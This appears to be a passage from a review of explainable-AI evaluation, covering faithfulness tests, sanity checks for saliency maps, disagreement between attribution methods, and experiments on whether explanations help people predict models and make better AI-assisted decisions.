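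These tests take little computation and don't require knowing the right answer, but the score may fall just because a photograph with grey holes is unlike the classifier's training images. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also varied faithfulness in an experiment with people, reviews evidence that the results depend on how the program removes features and on which class the model predicted. Different versions of the test can also give conflicting results for the same explanation.

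Researchers can avoid the strange pictures by removing the supposedly important features from all the training data, training a new model and measuring how much accuracy it loses. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a 2019 benchmark of this kind found that many popular methods identified important features no better than random choice. However, the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. If the original classifier depended entirely on snow and researchers remove the snow from every photograph, the new classifier may learn to rely on bare trees and may lose hardly any accuracy.

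Another approach is to generate data in which researchers know what determines the label, such as a bump at a certain point on a curve. They then train a model on the data and measure how much the explanation overlaps with the bump. With real images, they can compare the explanation with regions that experts have outlined. One such comparison on chest X-rays, which *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* also cites, found that all seven heat-map methods located disease significantly less well than radiologists did.

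This kind of test can go wrong when a model reaches the right answer in an unintended way. Baer and colleagues note that high accuracy does not guarantee that a model relies on the planted feature. If an X-ray model used a hospital's watermark, the test would fail a faithful heat map that highlighted the watermark and pass an unfaithful one that highlighted the lungs.

### Scrambling the network

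*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test of whether an explanation depends on what a network has learned. The test replaces the network's weights, which contain everything it has learned, with random numbers. This makes the network's predictions worthless, so an explanation that depends on what the network learned should change as well. The test requires neither altered pictures nor a known answer.

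They scrambled the layers one after another, starting at the output, and compared the heat maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses the last layer that detects visual patterns. Guided Backpropagation, which calculates gradients but discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map throughout. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM. The maps from these two methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has no connection with the network. They looked convincing because a person would expect a bird classifier to use the edges of the bird.

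In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled labels for the training images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the digit's shape was now unrelated to its label.

Integrated gradients passed the test only when the researchers kept the signs of the pixels' contributions. After scrambling, a person could still make out the bird, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their contributions stayed similar. But the signs changed, so pixels that had counted for the bird now often counted against it.

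Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that explanations should depend on the weights but dispute the use of this check to rank methods. A map of random noise would get an excellent score, because no two such maps are alike. Scrambling the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling. And in networks where some signals skip layers, scrambling a layer can leave the outputs similar. Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the check, clearly beat plain gradients in tests that covered parts of the image and measured the effect.

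This makes a middling score hard to interpret, but Guided Backpropagation still doesn't show what a network has learned, since its maps stayed the same even when every layer was random. It may have succeeded in the covering test because it traces the outlines of objects. Covering those outlines will disrupt almost any classifier, so a method that finds them can do well without depending on the particular network.

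*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the task affects both the trained network and the resulting map, so a method can seem to fail a sanity check because of the images used. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one heat map kept a similarity of 0.96 on a common measure after scrambling, which suggests failure. But only 11 per cent of the patches in its top tenth were the same as before, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance.

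Researchers still use the check routinely, but they measure the results more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one popular similarity measure because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports that a system that explains its classifications by the parts of an object passed unusually clearly. When its designers scrambled the learned examples that represent each class, accuracy on bird species fell from 92 to 1.5 per cent, and the correlation between the old and new rankings of parts fell from one to zero.

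The same idea works for newer tools that label features inside language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each feature, and the label scored well if a language model could use it to pick out the text that activated the feature. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. Features of the random models mostly responded to one or a few words, which made them easy to label correctly. A high score therefore does not show that researchers have found anything the model learned.

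### When explanations disagree

Developers who distrust one attribution method often run several. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often the methods agree. They also asked data scientists what they would count as a disagreement. One described two explanations of the same refused loan that differed on whether a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

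Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, to models trained on four datasets. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. The methods agreed more on tables with few columns. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with large patches, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Integrated gradients and a smoothed version of plain gradients had almost no correlation when compared pixel by pixel.

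Later versions of the methods still have this problem. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them rather differently. Whether the borrower owned a home ranked first in LIME but only eleventh in SHAP. Depending on the method, a refused applicant could be told that renting was the main problem or that it hardly mattered.

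Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the bank's original formula, the gradients ranked missed payments first, with a weight of 0.5, and debt third, with 0.04. Comparing the applicant with a typical borrower put debt first, with 0.6, just ahead of missed payments. Both rankings are faithful, because the gradients measure the effect of one more missed payment or one more percentage point of debt, while the comparison reflects the applicant's distance from the typical borrower.

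Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that they are faithful to the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. In one set of tests, three methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, agreed moderately to strongly with one another but corresponded poorly with the measured effects.

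Tests of faithfulness, which should settle such disputes, also disagree with each other. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two such tests to explanations that language models had written in prose. On five datasets, the tests gave opposite results in 46 to 53 per cent of cases on average, about as often as two coin tosses would differ. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) suggests that the disagreement is partly conceptual. Some researchers count an explanation as faithful if the model's internal calculation uses the features it names, others if removing those features lowers the model's score. Researchers first have to specify what the explanation is supposed to tell its user, because more careful measurement cannot settle that difference.

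### Language models as stand-in users

Forward simulation tests understanding more directly, but testing with volunteers is slow and expensive, so some researchers have replaced them with language models. The language model is given explanations of a classifier's past decisions and then predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts. If the explanations improve its predictions, they presumably contain useful information.

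Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found two faults in this method. They tested it on classifiers of film reviews, news stories, short biographies and expressions of emotion. The explanations were concepts the classifier relied on, highlighted words or written reasons. Explanations raised the scores only slightly with three of the four stand-ins and did not help with the fourth.

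The stand-ins seem to have classified the texts themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no examples or explanations, they still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Poché and colleagues had chosen test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A stand-in that always gave the true answer would therefore score 0.5. To reach 0.7, it also had to match at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for both. The content of the explanations made little difference. For the class "dentist" in a set of medical biographies, one method supplied the concept "Dentistry, teeth" and another supplied "Professor, Faculty", yet both methods scored 0.712 on that set.

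One remedy is to hide the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0" and the stand-in has to learn from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation that only named the predicted class. It revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon" but not how the classifier recognised surgeons, yet it beat every real method. They recommend including such a leak as a baseline in future tests, along with several different stand-ins and more of the classifier's mistakes. The stand-ins may still have used the explanations. Gains were clearest on hard tasks, such as telling annoyance from anger.

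Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found much larger effects with a counterfactual version of the test. A language model answered a question about a short passage, and a stand-in tried to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the increase across three models in exactly correct predictions when the stand-in also saw an explanation of the original answer.

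| Explanation | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 |

Reasoning written before the answer again looks more informative than reasons written afterwards, but much of its benefit extended to predicting other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions by 24 points for its own answers and by about 18 points for the other models' answers. Most of the gain apparently came from help with the passage, which would make any competent reader's answers easier to predict.

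Both studies suggest that a stand-in's score depends on what the language model learned in training as well as on what the explanation contains. A stand-in may predict loan refusals well simply because it learned in training that lenders tend to refuse applicants with debt. It also processes every word of a long explanation, while a loan applicant may get tired or bored and stop reading.

### A faithful explanation that nobody understands

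Automated tests are most useful for rejecting explanations. If a heat map stays the same when all the network's weights are randomized, it cannot reveal what the network learned, even if users find it satisfying. Passing a test is weaker evidence, because it rules out only the fault the test was designed to detect. Even a perfectly faithful explanation, such as the bank's formula, may mean nothing to the people it is for.

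Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness to the reader as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility, each needing its own test. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, propose using algorithmic tests to check the part of a system that generates explanations, and studies with people to check how the system presents them. They cite research in which people misread a decision tree because they assumed that the question at the top was the most important one. Comparing the explanation with the model could not have exposed that mistake, because the tree was both the explanation and the model.

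## Experiments on predicting what the system will do

People who understand what a model's output depends on should be able to predict what it will do with a new case. For example, a loan officer who knows that the bank's model counts debt payments and ignores time in the job can predict that it will refuse someone with heavy debts and a long-held job. Prediction is therefore the most direct test of whether an explanation has conveyed the model's criteria. Ratings of an explanation measure only how plausible people find it, and the quality of lending decisions also depends on what the officer knows about borrowers. A prediction is correct only if it matches what the model does, even when the model is wrong.

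### How the tests work

Before a forward simulation, participants usually study some cases and the model's outputs, with or without explanations, so that researchers can check whether the explanations improved the participants' predictions. Most of the counterfactual simulations below ask people to predict the output for an altered case, not to find a change that reverses the output.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A language model answers that dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect the model to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model behaves, even though the model's answer about dolphins was true.

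People can score well on a poorly designed test without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their test to prevent this. LIME's display includes a predicted probability, so anyone who sees it beside the test case can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained some cases and tested people on others. Most models are usually right, so people who can do the task themselves will predict well just by giving the true answer. For this reason, Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. They also measured how well the same people predicted after studying the examples without explanations, and required an answer to every question so that nobody could skip the hard ones.

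### Heat maps with a known amount of error

Researchers rarely know exactly how faithful a real explanation is, so they struggle to measure how much faithfulness matters to users. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing both the model and its explanations. They drew wandering curves of 200 points and added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points wide, at a random place. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so a person could not tell by eye which one determined the class.

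A heat map marked the part of the curve that the supposed AI had used. To predict the AI's answer, people still had to check whether that part went up or down. The researchers made some heat maps less faithful by sliding the marked region sideways, so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it covered the real feature, instead of 100 per cent. Each of 200 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw heat maps at only one of these four levels. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

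| Correctness of heat map | Participants | Mean accuracy (chance = .50) | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower with heat maps that were 70 or 55 per cent correct than with fully correct ones. The drop from 70 to 55 per cent made no meaningful difference, probably because people at 70 per cent were already close to guessing. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with both a 15-percentage-point loss in accuracy and no loss.

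The averages don't show the split between participants who learned to predict the AI and those who didn't. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others did little better than a coin toss. When the heat maps were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful heat maps therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the coloured regions, and not the curve, when asked what the AI was using.

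The experiment is good evidence that faithfulness can affect understanding, but that even perfect faithfulness does not guarantee it. It is weaker evidence about how unfaithful a heat map can be before understanding suffers, because real heat maps have errors other than being shifted sideways. Every group saw a heat map, so the experiment cannot show whether the poor ones were merely useless or did harm by drawing people's attention to the wrong place.

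### Heat maps on photographs

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had earlier tested six real heat-map methods with 1,150 people. Each of the three tasks involved a different classifier. The first sorted huskies from wolves and relied on the background, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues built to demonstrate LIME. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people can hardly tell apart. The third was meant to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes but often got them wrong.

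Participants studied 15 photographs with the classifier's answers, five at a time. After each set, they predicted its answers for seven new photographs, without seeing heat maps. One comparison group studied the photographs without heat maps, and another saw maps of whatever was visually striking in the picture, unrelated to the classifier. The table gives accuracy in the last of the three tests.

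| Task | No heat map | Unrelated map | Range across the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 67.9% to 84.1% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 79.5% to 86.3% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% to 62.6% |

With the three tests combined, GradCAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the image) and a method that covers parts of the image gave significant improvements on the huskies. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaves. None of the six methods helped with the foxes.

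Colin and colleagues also gave each method a faithfulness score from a deletion test. The scores did not predict which methods would help people, and some of the highest-scoring methods helped least. A better predictor was how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. Snow is easy to recognise once a heat map highlights it, while a viewer who sees a fox's ears highlighted still doesn't know what about the ears made the classifier choose one species over the other. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the study had only three tasks.

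This result may differ from that of the experiment on curves, where faithfulness did matter, because Colin and colleagues' six methods also differed in how detailed and cluttered their maps looked. Those differences could easily mask an effect of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues kept the appearance the same and varied faithfulness much more deliberately.

### A language model's own reasons

Explanations in sentences can name what mattered, so they might be easier to use than colours. Hong and Roth (2026) tested written explanations with 28 volunteers and GPT-4 in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The model answered yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Volunteers saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. They did this once without an explanation and once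 with either reasoning written before the answer or a justification written afterwards. They were instructed to predict the model's answer rather than give their own.

Explanations raised participants' accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. How much the explanations helped depended on how the researchers had produced the follow-up questions.

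| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Changes a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

The benefit of explanations depended on the type of question. They gave no benefit on questions written by language models and a gain of six points on questions with an added fact. Each row rests on 100 questions, so six points is a small number of answers. When the follow-up differed little from the original, people could guess that the model would give the same answer, which left explanations little room to help. When the follow-up reversed an assumption, people did worse than a coin toss, and the explanation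 often didn't cover the condition that had changed.

The volunteers' notes show how explanations could help or mislead. From an explanation that mentioned programmes that give eligible pupils free or cheaper lunches, one volunteer drew a rule to apply to a new question about school lunches. Another explanation compared mail carriers' work with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of persuasive details leading people from a right prediction to a wrong one.

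This is weak evidence that the explanations improved understanding. The volunteers predicted the answers twice, and no comparison group did so without explanations both times, so a second look could account for a gain of two points. (Language models standing in for people in the same study gained about 15 or 31 points, depending on the model, so their scores are a poor guide to how much people learn.)

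### Readable formulas and large errors

People should do better in these tests with a readable model, because they can calculate its output instead of guessing. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a formula. A short version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. A longer version also used six other facts, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the formula's weights, and others saw only the resulting price. The short and long versions gave the same rounded prices for ordinary flats, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

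People who saw the short formula predicted the model's prices most accurately, both in the first experiment and in a second that used typical American prices. People who saw the long formula did worst, even compared with those who saw no weights at all. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments. The long formula had eight weights, which is few for machine learning but apparently more than people could use in their heads.

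The experiments also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made the price far too high. People who saw the weights could in principle have worked this out, but in the first two experiments they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't see them.

One possible reason is that people had to predict the model's price before giving their own estimate. Those who saw the weights accurately predicted the model's inflated price, so they started from a figure that was too high. Those who didn't see them predicted a lower price because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in a fourth experiment by dropping the prediction step, and people who saw the weights still did worse. The difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed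 out the flat's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. It was also absent in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model. The most likely explanation is that the weights distracted people from the flat itself.

Someone who can predict a model's output may therefore still fail to notice when it is wrong. While adding up the points to work out that the points card will refuse an applicant, the loan officer might overlook a sign that the applicant's file contains another person's missed payment.

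### Simple accounts of a black box

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken a course in computing or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted from census-style records whether someone earned more than $50,000. The first method was LIME. The second, Anchor, gives an if-then rule that nearly always holds for similar cases. The third lists a series of small changes that would reverse the output. The fourth is a neural network that classifies each case by its similarity to a typical example and shows people that example. The fifth combines the other four.

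LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 points, from about 71 per cent, but by only 1 point on film reviews. The typical examples raised accuracy by almost 10 points in counterfactual tests, from about 63 per cent, but did not help in forward tests. No other improvement was statistically significant, even when students saw all the explanations together. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and one in 20 would normally look significant by chance. The margins of error were also wide, so the true gain from LIME on the income records could plausibly be anything from 2 to 20 points.

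Individual cases suggest why some explanations helped and others failed. The model rated one review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two," as positive, and LIME attributed the rating to the words "funny" and "moment". Both words remained in the altered version, so people could infer that the rating would stay positive, and it did. For another review, Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" made the rating positive. The test replaced "bittersweet" with "teary". Because the rule stated only what was enough for a positive rating, people couldn't tell from it whether removing the word would reverse the rating.

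Two larger experiments in 2026 followed up these results using tabular data. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested how well 335 people could predict the outputs of models with five inputs. Most of them practised with LIME or SHAP scores, while a smaller group never saw any. Those who had practised with scores generally predicted better than the others, even after the researchers took the scores away. This is more convincing than good performance with the scores on the screen, where people can simply add up the bars for each answer. The pattern varied among the three datasets, and not everyone used the scores as intended. When the display gave the size of each input's contribution but not its direction, an estimated 22 to 35 per cent of people ignored it, and a few treated the size of the contribution as the value of the input.

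In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two ways of imitating a neural network: a small decision tree and a set of weights. The 340 participants predicted how the network would classify wines or mushrooms from six measurements. Each imitation agreed with the network on 90 per cent of the test cases, so a participant who followed either one perfectly would have scored 90 per cent.

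When people could see the tree, they predicted correctly for 79 per cent of the mushrooms and 75 per cent of the wines. From memory, they were right for 64 per cent of each. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, so the weights seem easier to remember than the tree. Neither format was better overall. For the wines, where each measurement had a fairly steady effect, people predicted better from memory with the weights. For the mushrooms, they predicted better with the tree while they could see it, probably because the relationships were less regular.

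People found it much harder to reverse an output. When they could change one measurement of a wine, they succeeded 44 per cent of the time if they had learned the weights and 27 per cent if they had learned the tree. A loan applicant who receives a short decision tree may thus understand why the bank refused her but still choose the wrong thing to change. If the bank calculates a counterfactual for her, she doesn't have to work out what to change.

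### The three approaches side by side

The following table sets out the main results by approach. The changes are in percentage points unless the row describes them in words.

| Approach | Explanation | Source | Effect on predicting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable models | Price formula with two inputs | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Better than with the weights hidden |
| Interpretable models | Price formula with eight inputs | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Worse than with the weights hidden |
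| Deep explanation | GradCAM heat maps of huskies and wolves | Colin and colleagues | +21 |
| Deep explanation | Six kinds of heat map of foxes | Colin and colleagues | −5 to +4, none significant |
| Deep explanation | Typical examples, counterfactual test | Hase and Bansal | +10 |
| Deep explanation | GPT-4's own reasons | Hong and Roth | +2 |
| Model induction | LIME on income records | Hase and Bansal | +11 |
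| Model induction | LIME on film reviews | Hase and Bansal | +1, not significant |

We cannot rank the approaches from these figures, because the tasks and participants differ. Only Hase and Bansal tested two approaches on the same tasks, and their margins of error were too wide to show which worked better. Results vary as much within an approach as between approaches. Explanations succeeded most clearly when they involved a few things that people already have a name for, such as bathrooms, snow or a column in a table. They did worst when they were long or pointed to something people could not describe. A designer who wants users to predict what a system will do would probably learn more by testing a particular explanation on them than by choosing an approach on principle.

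### Feeling that one understands

Asking participants whether they understand an AI is a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict it. In the experiment on curves, 59 per cent of people with fully correct heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With heat maps that were 70 or 55 per cent correct, 40 and 37 per cent still agreed, although hardly anyone in those groups could predict the AI. Ratings of understanding correlated with prediction accuracy only in the group with fully correct heat maps (.28 to .43), and mainly among people who already predicted well. Participants who had not learned the rule could not tell this from their own sense of understanding.

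Hase and Bansal likewise found no sign that better-rated explanations led to better predictions. For film reviews, a rating one point higher on their seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points. The volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers became far more confident but barely more accurate, which is worrying for anyone who has to decide when to trust a system.

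People's confidence in their answers can be informative. In a test of explanations based on parts of birds, *Keeping Parts Honest* reports an average confidence of 2.95 on a four-point scale for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones, so people apparently had some sense of which answers were correct. But this sense may come from knowing birds rather than from understanding the model, and it would not help a loan applicant who knows neither the model nor lending.

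### What a correct prediction leaves open

People can predict a system without being able to state its rule. Of the 23 participants who saw fully correct heat maps and predicted at least 16 of 20 answers correctly, 12 named the right pattern, 9 described a different one and 2 reported none. Those who didn't name it may have learned to link the shape under the coloured region with an answer without putting the link into words, or they may just have described an unfamiliar pattern badly. Conversely, of the 17 people who named the pattern after seeing heat maps that were 85 per cent correct, 9 predicted fewer than 16 answers correctly. Baer and colleagues warn that short written answers are hard to classify, so some of this mismatch may be noise. The difference still matters at the bank, where an officer might predict refusals accurately but be unable to tell an applicant what the refusal depended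 on.

Some participants may also predict the model by doing its task themselves. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a test on texts that the models classified correctly 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A person who ignored the explanations and classified every text correctly would have predicted the models just as often. Language models used as stand-in participants seem to use the same shortcut. Choosing cases so that the model is wrong on half of them removes this advantage, but it is unrealistic, since the officer at a bank with a good model will see its mistakes much less often. Artificial curves also avoid the problem, because nobody has prior knowledge of them, but they exclude the knowledge that real users would bring, such as what doctors knew about asthma.

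The participants in these experiments are rarely the people for whom the explanations are meant. Most were students or online workers who spent less than an hour on a task that had no consequences for them. The prediction test in *InterroLang* (2023), a system that explains language models through dialogue, had six participants, four of whom were its own authors. In the comparison of trees and weights, screening excluded 300 people who failed the comprehension questions, nearly as many as the 340 who took part. A bank also has to explain its decisions to applicants like those 300. But a loan officer who works with one model for years sees far more than 15 or 20 examples, and could learn to predict it much better than any of these participants did.

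## Experiments on decisions made with an AI's help

A loan officer wants to lend to people who will repay, and predicting the output of the bank's model is useful mainly if it helps with that. The officer needs to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. To test whether explanations help, they usually give the same cases to three groups of people. One decides alone, another also sees the AI's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation.

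To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare people who see an AI's advice and an explanation with people who see only the advice, because the advice alone may account for any improvement over deciding unaided. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, made this comparison on real datasets. Advice tended to make people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further. The best predictor of people's accuracy was the accuracy of the AI.

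### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overruling it when it is right. Suppose an officer reviews 100 old applications for which the bank knows the right decision. The model's advice is correct for 80 of them, and the officer would decide 72 correctly without it. The invented counts below show what the officer does with the advice.

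| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 68 | 72 |
| Overrules right advice (under-reliance) | 12 | 8 |
| Follows wrong advice (over-reliance) | 12 | 16 |
| Overrules wrong advice | 8 | 4 |
| **Right decisions** | **76** | **76** |

The explanation made the officer more willing to follow the model, whether or not it was right. Under-reliance fell by four cases and over-reliance rose by four, so their combined total stayed the same. In both columns, the officer does better than when working alone but worse than the model alone.

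### Can people and an AI do better together than apart?

By 2020, several experiments had reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the participants. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. Anything that persuades people to follow such an AI will make their decisions more accurate, but using the AI alone would be more accurate still.

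Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from a law school admission test. Many failed the screening. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either words highlighted by LIME or phrases chosen by a researcher. No automated method could explain the law questions sensibly, so a researcher wrote short arguments based on a preparation book.

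On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88 per cent. On all three tasks, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but no explanation significantly improved on showing the AI's confidence alone. For the beer reviews and the law questions, as in the invented table above, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

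The book reviews were an exception, since explanations made people about 5 per cent more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes there were ones that most people could spot unaided, so they may have learned to be wary of it. Phrases chosen by a researcher helped no more than those chosen by LIME, so better explanations were not enough to solve the problem. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing reasons for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with it less often in those cases, but doubting the AI helped only if they found the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

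### Clinicians and biased models

In 2023, the medical journal JAMA published an experiment on people with more at stake and more specialist knowledge than online workers judging beer reviews. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The participants judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

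The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, then three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. For the age-biased model, the heat maps highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old people but irrelevant to pneumonia.

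| Model | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' 73 per cent accuracy without AI. With the biased models, the heat maps made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. The data are compatible with the heat maps lowering it by about 3 more points or raising it by up to about 7, but even a 7-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than with no AI. According to The Hospitalist, the loss of accuracy came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have.

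Jabbour and colleagues had expected clinicians to notice the problem, because the heat maps highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease. But the clinicians had to infer from highlighted bone that the model was using age, whereas the doctors who found the asthma rule could read the criterion directly.

The experiment was a web survey, its participants were younger than average, and specialists who read X-rays every day might have understood the heat maps better. In another experiment, which used an ordinary model rather than a biased one, heat maps helped specialists little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both a prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two figures was not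 significant.

### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference in average performance divided by how much individual performance typically varies. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Neither showing people an explanation nor showing them the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

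Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate on both. People classified 81 per cent of bird photographs correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They spotted only 55 per cent of fake hotel reviews alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, it will be harder for explanations to help as AI systems improve, because people will more often be the weaker partner.

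The results varied enormously between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular system. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, used 27 articles to examine the effect of explanations specifically. Among 7,706 participants who received advice with or without an explanation, those with explanations did slightly better on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself.

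These averages mostly describe feature attributions, the kind of explanation that most studies of AI-assisted decisions have tested (Cau and Spano, 2025, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*). Attributions from LIME or SHAP belong to model induction, while heat maps calculated inside a network belong to deep explanation. Interpretable models have been tested much less in this way, so a finding that "explanations" add little is only weak evidence about interpretable models such as points cards or concept bottlenecks.

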